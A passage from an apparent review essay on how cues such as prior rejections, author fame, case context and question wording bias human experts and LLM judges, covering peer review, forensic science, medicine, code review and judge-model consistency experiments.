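Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, raises the same objection and adds that Mahoney never measured what the reviewers believed. The dispute was heated, and some reviewers may have welcomed the negative result. This second problem worries me less than the small groups do, because a few such reviewers in each group would tend to hide a bias rather than create one.

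*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a larger trial by Emerson and colleagues at two orthopaedic journals. They invented a clinical trial and wrote it up twice, once with a positive main finding and once with no difference between the treatments. Both versions contained deliberate errors. Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a report. Among those who read the positive version, 97.3 percent recommended publication, compared with 80.0 percent of those who read the no-difference version. Reviewers reported an average of 0.41 planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although its text was the same in both.

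With about a hundred reviewers per version, chance is a much less plausible explanation here than in Mahoney's study. It is less clear that the result shows confirmation bias, because nobody asked the reviewers whether they expected the treatment to work. They may just have found a positive result more newsworthy. That could justify a more favorable recommendation, but it would hardly justify a higher score for the methods section, which they could read for themselves.

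The error counts also need careful interpretation. Boudreau describes an earlier test by Baxt and colleagues, in which 203 reviewers failed to report 68 percent of the major errors in a fake paper. Boudreau points out that such counts include only the errors that reviewers mention, and they may notice more. A reviewer who already means to accept a paper has less reason to list its small mistakes. The counts also don't show whether sensitivity changed, because they leave out how often reviewers criticized sound passages.

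Koehler (1993) came closer to measuring the effect of belief by testing advanced graduate students and surveying practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups favoured reports whose findings they agreed with. This bias was stronger in broad judgements, such as overall methodological quality, than in narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) asked psychologists to review an invented study that compared student activists with other students. The more liberal reviewers thought the study more publishable when its results showed the activists to be mentally healthier, while the less liberal reviewers showed no corresponding bias. Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) found that psychologists' ratings of research abstracts depended on the topic and the conclusion. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives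 underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, conclude from work of this kind that peer reviewers favour findings that support their prior beliefs, theories and politics.

The effect may be smaller in ordinary reviewing. In a later preregistered field experiment, described in Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results*, reviewers showed only a moderate preference for statistically significant results. Discover notes that the few earlier experiments of this type generally found larger effects. Records of real submissions are inconclusive. In *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results after adjustment for study quality, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with either no preference or a fairly strong one.

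### An earlier verdict

In a trial by Stelmakh and colleagues, novice reviewers scored a paper 0.78 points lower when they were told it had been rejected before. The paper's first page included a short author checklist. For the control group, the checklist asked only whether the authors had submitted their code. For the other group, it also stated that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected the paper. Because the trial controlled what each group was told, its result does not depend on guesses about anyone's beliefs. The participants thought they were competing for a place as reviewers at another leading conference, so they had good reason to be careful, and they wrote longer reviews than that conference's regular reviewers did.

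The confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.24 to 1.30 points on the ten-point scale, so the true effect could be fairly small or more than a point. Reviewers also rated four criteria on five-point scales. Their ratings fell by 0.46 for quality, 0.44 for clarity and 0.36 for significance. The 0.21 drop for originality was not statistically significant. Reviewers' confidence in their scores did not change.

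Some drop in the overall score could be reasonable. If a conference rejects 95 percent of weak papers and 60 percent of strong ones, a rejection multiplies the odds that a paper is weak by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, which raises an even chance to 61 percent. Without knowing how good the 19 papers were, we can't tell whether the reviewers lowered their scores too much. The lower clarity ratings are harder to justify, because reviewers can see for themselves how clearly a paper is written. They suggest that the rejection affected how reviewers read or rated the text, beyond any sensible inference about hidden faults.

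Even small shifts in scores can matter at a competitive conference. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from a 2012 conference that scored papers out of 4. Papers averaging 2.67 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33, a gap that one of three reviewers could create by changing a score by one point. The higher-scoring papers presumably had other advantages too, so the comparison overstates the effect of a single point.

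The result may not hold for senior reviewers, but there is some evidence that experts also respond to other people's verdicts. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), which Stelmakh and colleagues describe, medical school faculty scored real grant applications and then saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had generated these scores at random, above or below each reviewer's own. About 47 percent of the reviewers changed their scores, and all but one of the changes were towards the fake scores.

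That is a strong response, but grant panel members are expected to reach a consensus, so some may have shifted their positions to be cooperative without changing their minds. They had also finished reading before they saw the cue, so it could affect how they weighed their conclusions but not how they first searched for faults, whereas a rejection notice on page one can affect that search.

Not every test of social influence has found an effect. A large trial at a machine-learning conference found no evidence of herding in the discussions that reviewers hold after submitting their reports.

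### Famous and unknown authors

The largest effect in this group of experiments comes from an author's name. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Both also helped run the experiment. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Of those who agreed, some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some neither.

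The main comparison uses 313 reports from people whose invitation had not named an author. This matters because an author's name affects who agrees to review. Of those who replied, 38.5 percent accepted when the invitation named Smith and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. Those who accepted an invitation naming Inoua also judged more leniently than those who accepted an anonymous one.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
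|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers were nearly three times as likely to recommend rejection when they saw the name of Inoua, a novice, as when they saw the name of Smith, a laureate. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name improved the paper's reception more than Inoua's name harmed it. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

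Huber and colleagues interpret this as a halo effect, which seems right. A laureate's record might justify a reviewer in giving a little extra credit for what they cannot check, but hardly for figures they can see on the page. Because the paper's true quality is unknown, the experiment cannot show whether Smith's reviewers were too lenient or the others too harsh.

The experiment had many reviewers but only one paper and one pair of authors, and few authors are as famous as Smith. Weaker signs of status may influence reviewers much less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied whether the author came from a high-status country or university. They found only weak evidence that this affected the ratings. The two results are compatible,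 since reviewers can infer far less about an author from a university's name than from a Nobel prize, and have less to reinterpret in an abstract than in a whole paper.

Evidence from a real conference supports Huber's position. *The present and future of peer review* describes a computer science conference at which reviewers who could see the authors' details were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Names may change reviewers' recommendations without changing how many errors they find. In a 1998 trial that Boudreau discusses, Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in a medical paper, and reviewers reported roughly two of them whether or not they knew who the authors were.

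### Anchoring on one's own first score

At many computer science conferences, authors can respond to reviews before the final decision, but they often complain that this achieves nothing. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers changed their scores in under 10 percent of reviews after authors responded. The responses may have been weak, or reviewers may have become attached to their first scores. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation in a randomised trial and found no significant evidence for it.

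The 108 participants were computer scientists who had a PhD or were working towards one. Each reviewed the same invented paper, about a tool that detects untrustworthy products in online shops. The control group saw the main result in an animated graph, in which the tool raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. For the other group, the animation was stuck on its first frame and showed a rise to only 2.23. After these participants had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews.

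In a real exchange, a reviewer may keep a low score because the authors' answer is unconvincing or their original mistake suggests carelessness. In this experiment, the correction was the same for everyone and the authors were not to blame. Both groups had seen the same paper by the end, so any remaining difference should come from having scored the weaker version first.

| Average score | First score | Revised score | Control group |
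|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The evaluation score measures how well the evidence supports the conclusions, and its revised average matched the control group's. The overall score closed about three quarters of the gap, yet 39 of the 54 participants who had seen the frozen graph left their overall score unchanged. They were not necessarily being stubborn. Comparison with the control group shows that the better graph raised the score by only about half a point on average, so many reviewers had little reason to change theirs.

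Liu and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen control score would be higher than a randomly chosen revised score, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and anchoring would raise it. For the evaluation score they found 0.49, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.59. The interval excludes 0.64, the value before the revisions, so the trial is good evidence that reviewers did not simply stick to their first evaluation, though it does not rule out weaker anchoring.

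The overall score is much less informative. The value after revision was 0.50, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.61. That interval includes 0.59, the value before revision, which would have been the result if nobody had changed a score. Liu and colleagues had planned the size of the trial using data from a real conference, but their participants' scores varied more. With that much variation, 54 people per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the whole gap of 0.52 available for anchoring.

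Unconfident reviewers may anchor more, based on an exploratory comparison. Their revised overall scores averaged 5.62 in the experimental group and 6.15 in the control group, while confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both. Each group had only 13 unconfident reviewers, so the result only justifies running another study.

The trial also left out the social side of reviewing, since nobody had to back down in front of colleagues or admit a mistake to an author. The anchor was the reviewer's own score, which they knew was based on a broken graph, so the result is weak evidence on whether reviewers can resist a score that someone else supplies. The matching test for a language model would be to ask it to review a paper, then show it a corrected version and ask for a revised review in the same conversation.

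### Beliefs, cues and the six predictions

Before repeating Mahoney's experiment on a language model, researchers would have to establish how the model answers questions about the effect of rewards on children, for example by asking it many times without a manuscript. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a harsh review of the negative version reflected the model's existing leaning, a general preference for positive results or an instruction to be critical. An experiment like Huber's doesn't need this step because the paper stays the same and only the author's name changes. The experiments on rejections, fake scores and authors' names are therefore the right human benchmark for most tests on models, rather than those by Mahoney, Koehler and Abramowitz.

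The two groups of experiments support different predictions. The best evidence that people scrutinise unwelcome material more harshly comes from the errors that Mahoney's and Emerson's reviewers reported, but both experiments varied the manuscript's findings. Stelmakh and colleagues showed that telling reviewers a paper had previously been rejected lowers their scores, but did not plant errors to test whether it also makes them look harder. These experiments therefore leave open whether a cue alone produces uneven scrutiny.

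The contrast between the effects of a Nobel laureate's name and a university's name fits the prediction that more credible cues have more influence. This evidence is only suggestive because the names were tested in separate studies with different materials. A proper test would attach several sources of differing reliability to the same paper.

Expertise does not make reviewers immune to bias. Mahoney, Emerson and Huber all found it in people whom journals would ordinarily ask for a review. None of the three compared these reviewers with novices, so expertise might still reduce the effect. In the anchoring trial, junior and senior participants gave similar results, but the trial found no clear anchoring, so it can't show whether seniority reduces it.

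None of these experiments asked reviewers whether the cue or the finding had influenced them, but indirect evidence suggests they would not have said so. Mahoney's reviewers justified their rejections by criticizing the study's design and analysis, and Stelmakh's reviewers were just as confident with the rejection notice as without it. Clark and colleagues cite a similar case involving ethics boards, which rejected proposals to study discrimination against white men more often than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but did not apply them consistently.

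The most direct evidence on whether a personal stake adds to the effect is observational. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) compared reviewers whose work a paper cited with reviewers whose work it did not, across 1,314 papers at two conferences. After allowing for differences in reviewer expertise and paper quality, it estimated that being cited raised the score a reviewer gave by about 0.23 on a five-point scale at one of the conferences. Citations help a researcher's career, so self-interest is a plausible cause, but a reviewer may also honestly think better of a paper that builds on work they consider important.

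These experiments give little support to the prediction about ambiguity. The closest test comes from Mahoney's two groups with mixed results, who saw an unclear graph and a discussion section that interpreted it. The slant of the discussion made no significant difference, and both groups mostly wanted to reject the paper. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the reviewers' comments suggest another reason for the lack of a difference. Several reviewers treated the ambiguity itself as a fault, and a slanted discussion can have very little influence on a reviewer who rejects unclear evidence outright.

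## Evidence from forensic, medical and software experts

Fingerprint examiners, doctors and programmers often know someone else's opinion before they begin. A detective may have named a suspect, a colleague may have suggested a diagnosis, or another reviewer may have commented on the code. Researchers can often establish the right answer in these fields, which nobody could do for most of the manuscripts. The studies vary in strength. Some assigned cues at random, while others gave experts their own old cases again or compared a verdict from a real investigation with outsiders' verdicts.

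### Fingerprints judged twice

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American who had nothing to do with them. Several other examiners confirmed the match, and Mayfield was arrested before the error was discovered. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used this mistake as misleading context when retesting five examiners on prints from their own old cases. The examiners had 17 years' experience on average and had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year, without knowing when. For each of them, the researchers found a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. A colleague then gave the examiner the pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched.

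Only one examiner called the prints a match again. Three now declared a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who heard no story, had confirmed all five pairs as matches, so the changed verdicts were very probably mistakes. The result surprised David Charlton, one of the researchers, who ran a police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he had been certain that examiners would stick to their verdicts and had urged Dror not to waste his time.

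The sample was tiny, and another weakness is that nobody retested the examiners without the story. Even without any prompting, examiners contradict themselves about 10 percent of the time when they see the same prints again, according to research that Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) review. If each of the five had a 10 percent chance of changing their verdict, four or more would do so about once in 2,200 such tests. If these prints were harder than usual and the chance was 30 percent, it would still happen only 3 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. But with only five people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who would change their verdict runs from 28 to over 99 percent, which is too wide to show how common the problem is.

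The story was also far stronger evidence than most cues. An examiner who believed it would conclude that the prints came from different people, because the investigators had cleared Mayfield. "Non-match" would have been a sensible answer if the examiners had been asked to weigh all the evidence. However, Dror and colleagues had told them to ignore the background and judge only the prints, and three of them still reported a definite non-match. The story had given them this conclusion, but they presented it as the result of their own examination. The test recorded only their verdicts, so it is unknown whether they saw the ridges differently or just deferred to the story.

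In a second retest with more ordinary cues, Dror and Charlton gave six experienced examiners eight sets of prints each, according to slides on the National Academies website. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that the examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The usual rate is about 10 percent, so the rise is modest, and with six examiners it could easily be chance. The result is probably still a better guide to everyday casework than the four out of five in the Madrid test.

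### A DNA mixture from a real case

*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) draws on a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers testified against other men in return for a lighter sentence. State law did not allow this testimony without corroboration, so the prosecution depended on the DNA. The sample was a mixture from several people, which is much harder to interpret than DNA from one person. The analysts concluded that one of the accused could not be excluded as a contributor.

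Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 DNA examiners who knew nothing about the plea deal. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the original analysts.

The context may not explain this difference, because nobody randomly assigned analysts to hear about the plea deal, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in training or habits. One of the 17 reached the original verdict without the story, so the original analysts might have done so too. Researchers are also more likely to pick a case if its verdict already looks doubtful, and in such a case outsiders would tend to disagree even if the context had no effect. Dror and Hampikian claim only that the context may have influenced the verdict. Later summaries often drop this caution. The paper on facial recognition, for instance, describes analysts who reached different opinions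 if they knew about the plea bargain, which makes it sound like a controlled comparison.

The disagreement among the 17 examiners is firmer evidence. They all worked in one laboratory and followed the same guidelines, yet they reached three different conclusions from identical data. Dror and Hampikian also cite work by John Butler, who sent many laboratories the same DNA mixture. The laboratories' estimates of the probability that a random person would fit the profile ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 quadrillion, a 2.7-billion-fold difference. When trained people vary this much without any cue, a single changed verdict is weak evidence that a cue caused the change.

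### The wider forensic record

In 2019 Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, published a systematic review of 29 studies. They cover 14 forensic disciplines, but 11 of the studies concern fingerprints, and no other discipline has more than three. In one study, researchers tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affect an anthropologist's opinion of its sex. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, published the team's summary of the review.

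Among studies of practitioners and trainees, 9 of the 11 that supplied information about the suspect or the crime found that it influenced conclusions. All four that revealed an earlier examiner's decision, the closest forensic counterpart to the rejection note on a manuscript, also found an influence. Another four tested how examiners receive comparison samples, for example whether they compare a hair from the crime scene with one suspect's hair or with a line-up of several people's, and all four found an effect.

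These counts make it hard to believe that forensic scientists are immune to bias, but they don't measure how large its influence is. A study counts the same whether two verdicts changed or fifty. Journals also tend to prefer positive findings, so studies that found no effect may be missing from the count.

In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) gave fingerprint examiners and students varying amounts of case information before they compared prints and shoe marks. Hiding all of the information, or only the irrelevant parts, made no detectable difference to their judgements.

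One possible reason is that the evidence was too clear. In earlier laboratory work that Dror and colleagues describe, emotional case material made students more likely to see a match when the fingerprints were ambiguous, but hardly affected their judgments of clear matches and clear non-matches. This directly supports the prediction that cues matter more when the material is ambiguous, although it comes from students. An examiner's routine work presumably contains many clear pairs, so context could have a small effect on average even if it has a large effect on the hardest cases.

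### Is the caretaker evidence?

The most heated argument in this literature concerns forensic pathologists, the doctors who examine bodies after suspicious deaths. They often rule on the *manner* of death, which can be natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Pathology Decisions* (Dror, Melinek and colleagues, 2021) combined a record of casework with a randomised experiment.

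The record consisted of 1,024 death certificates for children under six in Nevada. Among deaths ruled either accident or homicide, pathologists had classed 36 percent of Black children's deaths as homicide, compared with 24 percent of white children's deaths. The researchers acknowledge that this difference can't establish bias, because nobody knows how the children died. A larger share of the Black children may have been victims of homicide. The difference was also barely statistically significant (odds ratio 1.81, confidence interval 1.01 to 3.25).

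In the experiment, 133 pathologists read about an invented case. A child of three and a half died soon after reaching hospital, with a fractured skull and bleeding around the brain. The caretaker reported finding the child unresponsive on the living-room floor. The case had two versions with the same medical findings. In one, the child was Black and the caretaker was the mother's boyfriend, while in the other the child was white and the caretaker was the grandmother.

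| Version | Pathologists | Homicide | Accident | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black child, mother's boyfriend | 65 | 35% | 6% | 58% |
| White child, grandmother | 68 | 13% | 28% | 59% |

More than half of each group declined to choose. Those who did choose leaned strongly towards homicide in the first version and towards accident in the second. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, the change in wording caused the difference.

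The cause could be the child's race, the caretaker or both, because the two changed together. Dror concedes this in *Racial Bias in Forensic Decision Making* (2023), as the original paper did. Many of the critics also argued that the caretaker was a legitimate reason to rule differently. Peterson and colleagues, for example, cited research showing that step-parents and unrelated caretakers are much more likely than a grandmother to abuse a child. Forensic Magazine's *Journal Editor Calls Out ‘Emotional’ Response to Controversial Study* describes the exchange, which ran to 22 letters.

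Bayes' rule gives this objection some support. Suppose the medical findings leave homicide and accident equally likely. Suppose also that the mother's boyfriend is the caretaker in 20 percent of homicides of this kind but only 5 percent of accidents, while a grandmother is the caretaker in 5 percent of the homicides and 10 percent of the accidents. The probability of homicide is then 80 percent with the boyfriend and 33 percent with the grandmother. I invented these figures to illustrate the argument, but if the real figures differ in the same direction, an ideal pathologist asked what probably happened would consider homicide more likely with the boyfriend than with the grandmother.

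Dror and his co-authors replied that this reasoning commits the *ecological fallacy*, which is to draw conclusions about an individual from facts about a group. One of them repeats the point in For the Defense, a magazine for defence lawyers, with the example that men are taller than women on average but you can't determine a person's sex from their height. The example is not very persuasive, because someone 190 centimetres tall is still much more likely to be a man. In the same way, a group statistic can shift the probability of homicide without proving it.

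The same article replies more convincingly that the abuse statistics may themselves be a product of suspicion. If investigators look harder at unrelated men, they will identify more of them as abusers, and pathologists who rely on those figures will add to them. A jury may also count the caregiver's identity twice, because it hears that evidence separately from the pathologist's opinion. The rule that forensic examiners should use only task-relevant information guards against this, but it is harder to apply to the manner of death, which by definition depends partly on circumstances.

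Both sides accept that pathologists need some context. According to a conference abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2016), outsiders mistake taking a medical history for cognitive bias. Dror has since told the US National Academies that forensic pathologists need context to do their job, and that the question is which context they should have and how they should use it.

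The critics seem right that the experiment doesn't prove that the pathologists were irrational, but it does show that a fact from outside the body can determine what appears on a death certificate. That would be troubling even if every pathologist had weighed the fact correctly, and more so if the child's race was responsible. In three of the published commentaries, critics demanded that the journal retract the paper, and the National Association of Medical Examiners complained to Dror's university. The university dismissed the complaint, and the bodies that the journal asked to investigate found no grounds for retraction.

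### Experts hired by one side

Experts in court often work for the prosecution or the defence, which gives them a reason to prefer one answer. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie et al., 2013) tested whether this affects their assessments. Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from case files, and deceived them about which side had hired them. The experts scored each offender on two standard scales for judging the risk of further crimes.

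Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. At that difference, if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the side made no difference.

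The differences were larger on the scale that requires more judgement, a checklist of psychopathic traits such as lack of remorse, than on the scale based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. This fits the prediction about ambiguity, since remorse is more open to interpretation than a conviction.

The experiment is the best support so far for the prediction that a stake in the verdict adds to the effect, because experts were assigned to sides at random. In the study of reviewers and citations, by contrast, reviewers who gained from a paper may have honestly valued it more. But the stake in Murrie's experiment combined several influences. An expert may hope for more work from the same lawyer, feel part of a team, or take the side's position as a hint about the offender. The last is an ordinary cue and involves no self-interest. Researchers could separate these influences by telling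 some experts what the lawyer hopes to show while having a neutral court pay them.

The study also had no group of experts working for neither side, so we can't tell from it whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Neal and Grisso discuss work by Murrie and Boccaccini in their review of bias in forensic mental health, where such assessments can affect how long someone is detained.

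### Searching and seeing with a diagnosis in mind

Few of the studies so far show what happens between the cue and the verdict. Research on doctors comes closer because it separately examines which information doctors ask for and what they notice.

Mendel and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick on wrong preliminary diagnoses*, gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a case that at first looked like depression but was Alzheimer's disease. The participants made a preliminary diagnosis, then chose which further information to read before making a final one. The researchers called this search confirmatory if it favoured information supporting the preliminary diagnosis.

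Only 13 percent of the psychiatrists looked mainly for evidence supporting their first diagnosis, compared with 25 percent of the students. But 70 percent of the psychiatrists who did so got the final diagnosis wrong, compared with 47 percent of those who searched evenly and 27 percent of those who looked mainly for evidence against their first diagnosis.

The 70 percent figure is rough because it represents about seven of ten people. The participants also chose how to search, so this part of the experiment shows only a correlation. Psychiatrists who were already sure of the wrong diagnosis may have seen little point in looking for contrary evidence, in which case their certainty would explain both the search and the error. The study is still valuable because it observed the search directly. It also suggests that only a minority of experts search one-sidedly, at least on this task.

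In a series of experiments that includes *Believing Is Seeing* (2002), LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman showed medical trainees photographs of patients along with a suggested diagnosis, which was either correct or plausible but wrong. Correct suggestions made the trainees' diagnoses more accurate, and wrong ones made them less accurate. In both cases, trainees reported more signs of the suggested disease.

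This is some of the clearest evidence that a cue can affect how people read the material itself. A trainee who merely deferred to the suggestion could have repeated the diagnosis without finding new signs in the photograph. Some trainees may have accepted the diagnosis first and then listed the signs they thought should go with it. In practice the result would be much the same, because the next doctor to read the notes would find a list of signs that seems to support the diagnosis independently.

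Correct suggestions can help reviewers notice real signs they would otherwise overlook, and this benefit deserves as much attention as the harm from wrong suggestions. Whether suggestions help overall depends on how often they are right. Suppose doctors diagnose 60 percent of cases correctly on their own, 80 percent with a correct suggestion and 30 percent with a wrong one. Suggestions will then improve their accuracy if more than 60 percent are correct. An experiment that uses only wrong suggestions will measure only the harm.

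### Comments and instructions in code review

Programmers reviewing code can usually see earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini and colleagues (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, ran an experiment with 85 developers to test whether such comments distract reviewers from other faults. Some developers saw an existing comment about one bug, and the code also contained another bug of the same type and one of a different type.

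The comment made a difference only when it was about a type of bug that reviewers don't normally look for. Developers who saw it were then more likely to find the second example of that type. They were no less likely to find the other type of bug, so there was no sign that the comment had narrowed their search. On a separate psychological test, about 70 percent of the same developers showed availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. A bias that appears on a general test therefore doesn't necessarily harm a person's professional work.

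In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) ran a code review experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years' professional experience. Reviewers asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those who were not. Adding a checklist of security problems brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the faults in the code.

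These results are much more encouraging than those from forensic science, probably because the cues differ. A comment about a bug directs the reviewer to a place in the code or a type of fault, without implying that the rest of the code is sound, and the reviewer can check the comment by reading the code. A confession or an earlier examiner's verdict provides the answer without pointing to any feature of the evidence. The main results also count only real faults found, so they do not show whether the request to look for security flaws made reviewers better at recognising them or only more willing to flag code.

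Context can also reduce what an expert finds. Criminal Legal News describes an experiment in which Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners, who recover evidence from computers and phones, the same evidence file with different background information. They reported that examiners whose information suggested the suspect was innocent found the fewest traces. Similarly, a note saying that code is safe could lead a reviewer to stop looking too early. Neither Spadini nor Braz tested such a note.

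### What expertise protects against

Expertise improves judgement, but only within a narrow range. In the experiment by Pena and colleagues, fingerprint examiners were better than students at recognising both matching and non-matching fingerprints, though no better on shoe marks. For this reason, Pena warns against using novices to study bias in forensic work in her dissertation on the same research, *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience*.

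Skill of this kind should give some indirect protection against cues, because more of the material is clear to a skilled reviewer. As in the earlier calculation for agent judges, suppose an expert starts at even odds and finds evidence of a fault with a likelihood ratio of 100. A contrary opinion with a ratio of 1/9 should not change the expert's verdict. For a novice whose examination yields a ratio of only 4, the same opinion lowers the probability of a fault to 31 percent, so the novice should change the verdict. The protection disappears when the evidence is as unclear to the expert as an ordinary case is to a novice, and people often call in experts for such cases.

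It is much less certain whether experts also give cues less undue weight. Mendel's psychiatrists searched one-sidedly about half as often as the students, but with 75 people in each group the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The article in For the Defense mentions researchers who argue that experts are instead easier to bias because they rely more on mental shortcuts. Most of the studies here had no novices for comparison, so they can't show which view is right. Pena and colleagues compared experts with students under the same cues, but the cues had no detectable effect on their judgements, so the experiment could not show which group resists cues better.

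Expertise also does not seem to make people aware of their own susceptibility to bias. The article also describes a 2017 survey in which 71 percent of forensic scientists thought cognitive bias was a problem in forensic science as a whole. Only 52 percent thought it was a problem in their own discipline, and 26 percent thought it could affect them personally. Some may be right about themselves, but these answers make it unwise to rely on experts to report when a cue has influenced them.

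## Experiments on models that judge text

Researchers can show a language model the same text thousands of times and change only the words around it. Some experiments reword the question, which tests for framing in the strict sense or something close to it. Others add a claim, such as a low earlier score or the name of a famous university, much like the experiments on humans that used rejection notices and authors' names. Nearly all of the experiments on models use LLM judges, which answer without tools.

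### The same question asked both ways

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 LLM judges opposite questions in separate prompts, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The other tasks were to judge whether an answer was true, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a reply to a harmful request gave usable help.

A consistent judge answers yes to one question and no to the other. The *inconsistency rate* is the percentage of items on which a judge gives the same answer to both. A judge that answered by coin toss would have an inconsistency rate of about 50%.

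| Judge | Truth | Harmful help | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |

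The numbers ending in B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models were mostly more consistent, but Qwen's 14B model contradicted itself on 71 percent of the toxicity items, compared with 6 percent for the 7B version.

Even GPT-5-mini, the most consistent judge, gave contradictory answers on about 6 percent of items. That figure is an upper limit on the effect of negation for this model, because almost any rewording will change a few answers.

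Rates above 50 percent suggest that a model often gives the same answer to both questions, as if the "non-" in "non-toxic" were missing. The smallest Llama model probably did this, since it showed almost no overall preference for yes or no. I would call that a misreading of the question rather than a bias towards what the question suggests.

Saying yes to both questions is called *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree whatever the question. It could come from confirmation bias. A judge might look for insults and find one when asked whether a comment is toxic, then look for polite phrases and find those when asked whether it is non-toxic. But a judge that says yes without weighing any evidence would give the same two answers, so we can't tell from the answers alone which happened.

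The four OpenAI judges instead tended to answer no. Confirmation bias should make a judge agree with whatever the question suggests, so it explains this poorly. A strict standard of proof would explain it better, since a judge that requires strong evidence before answering yes may answer no both when asked whether a borderline comment is toxic and when asked whether it is non-toxic.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change a model's choice between two items. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges decide which of two research hypotheses was more novel. The judges' preferences shifted between logically equivalent forms of the question. They also matched the scientists' own preferences only 53 to 61 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, so the judgments were uncertain enough for wording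 to affect them.

### Questions that name an answer

The legal question about a closed shop, which could be a "courts" or a "consumer" matter, comes from a benchmark by Kim and colleagues. They tested nine open models on cases from law, finance and medicine. In the multiple-choice part, they compared loaded questions with a neutral one that just listed the options. The models answered 55 to 62 percent of the neutral questions correctly. They averaged 70 to 90 percent when the framing favoured the right answer and 48 to 62 percent when it favoured a wrong one.

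These averages combine several kinds of framing, and the separate results are more revealing.

| Model | Question names the right answer | Question names a wrong answer | Neutral question, premise favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% correct | 28% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 67% |

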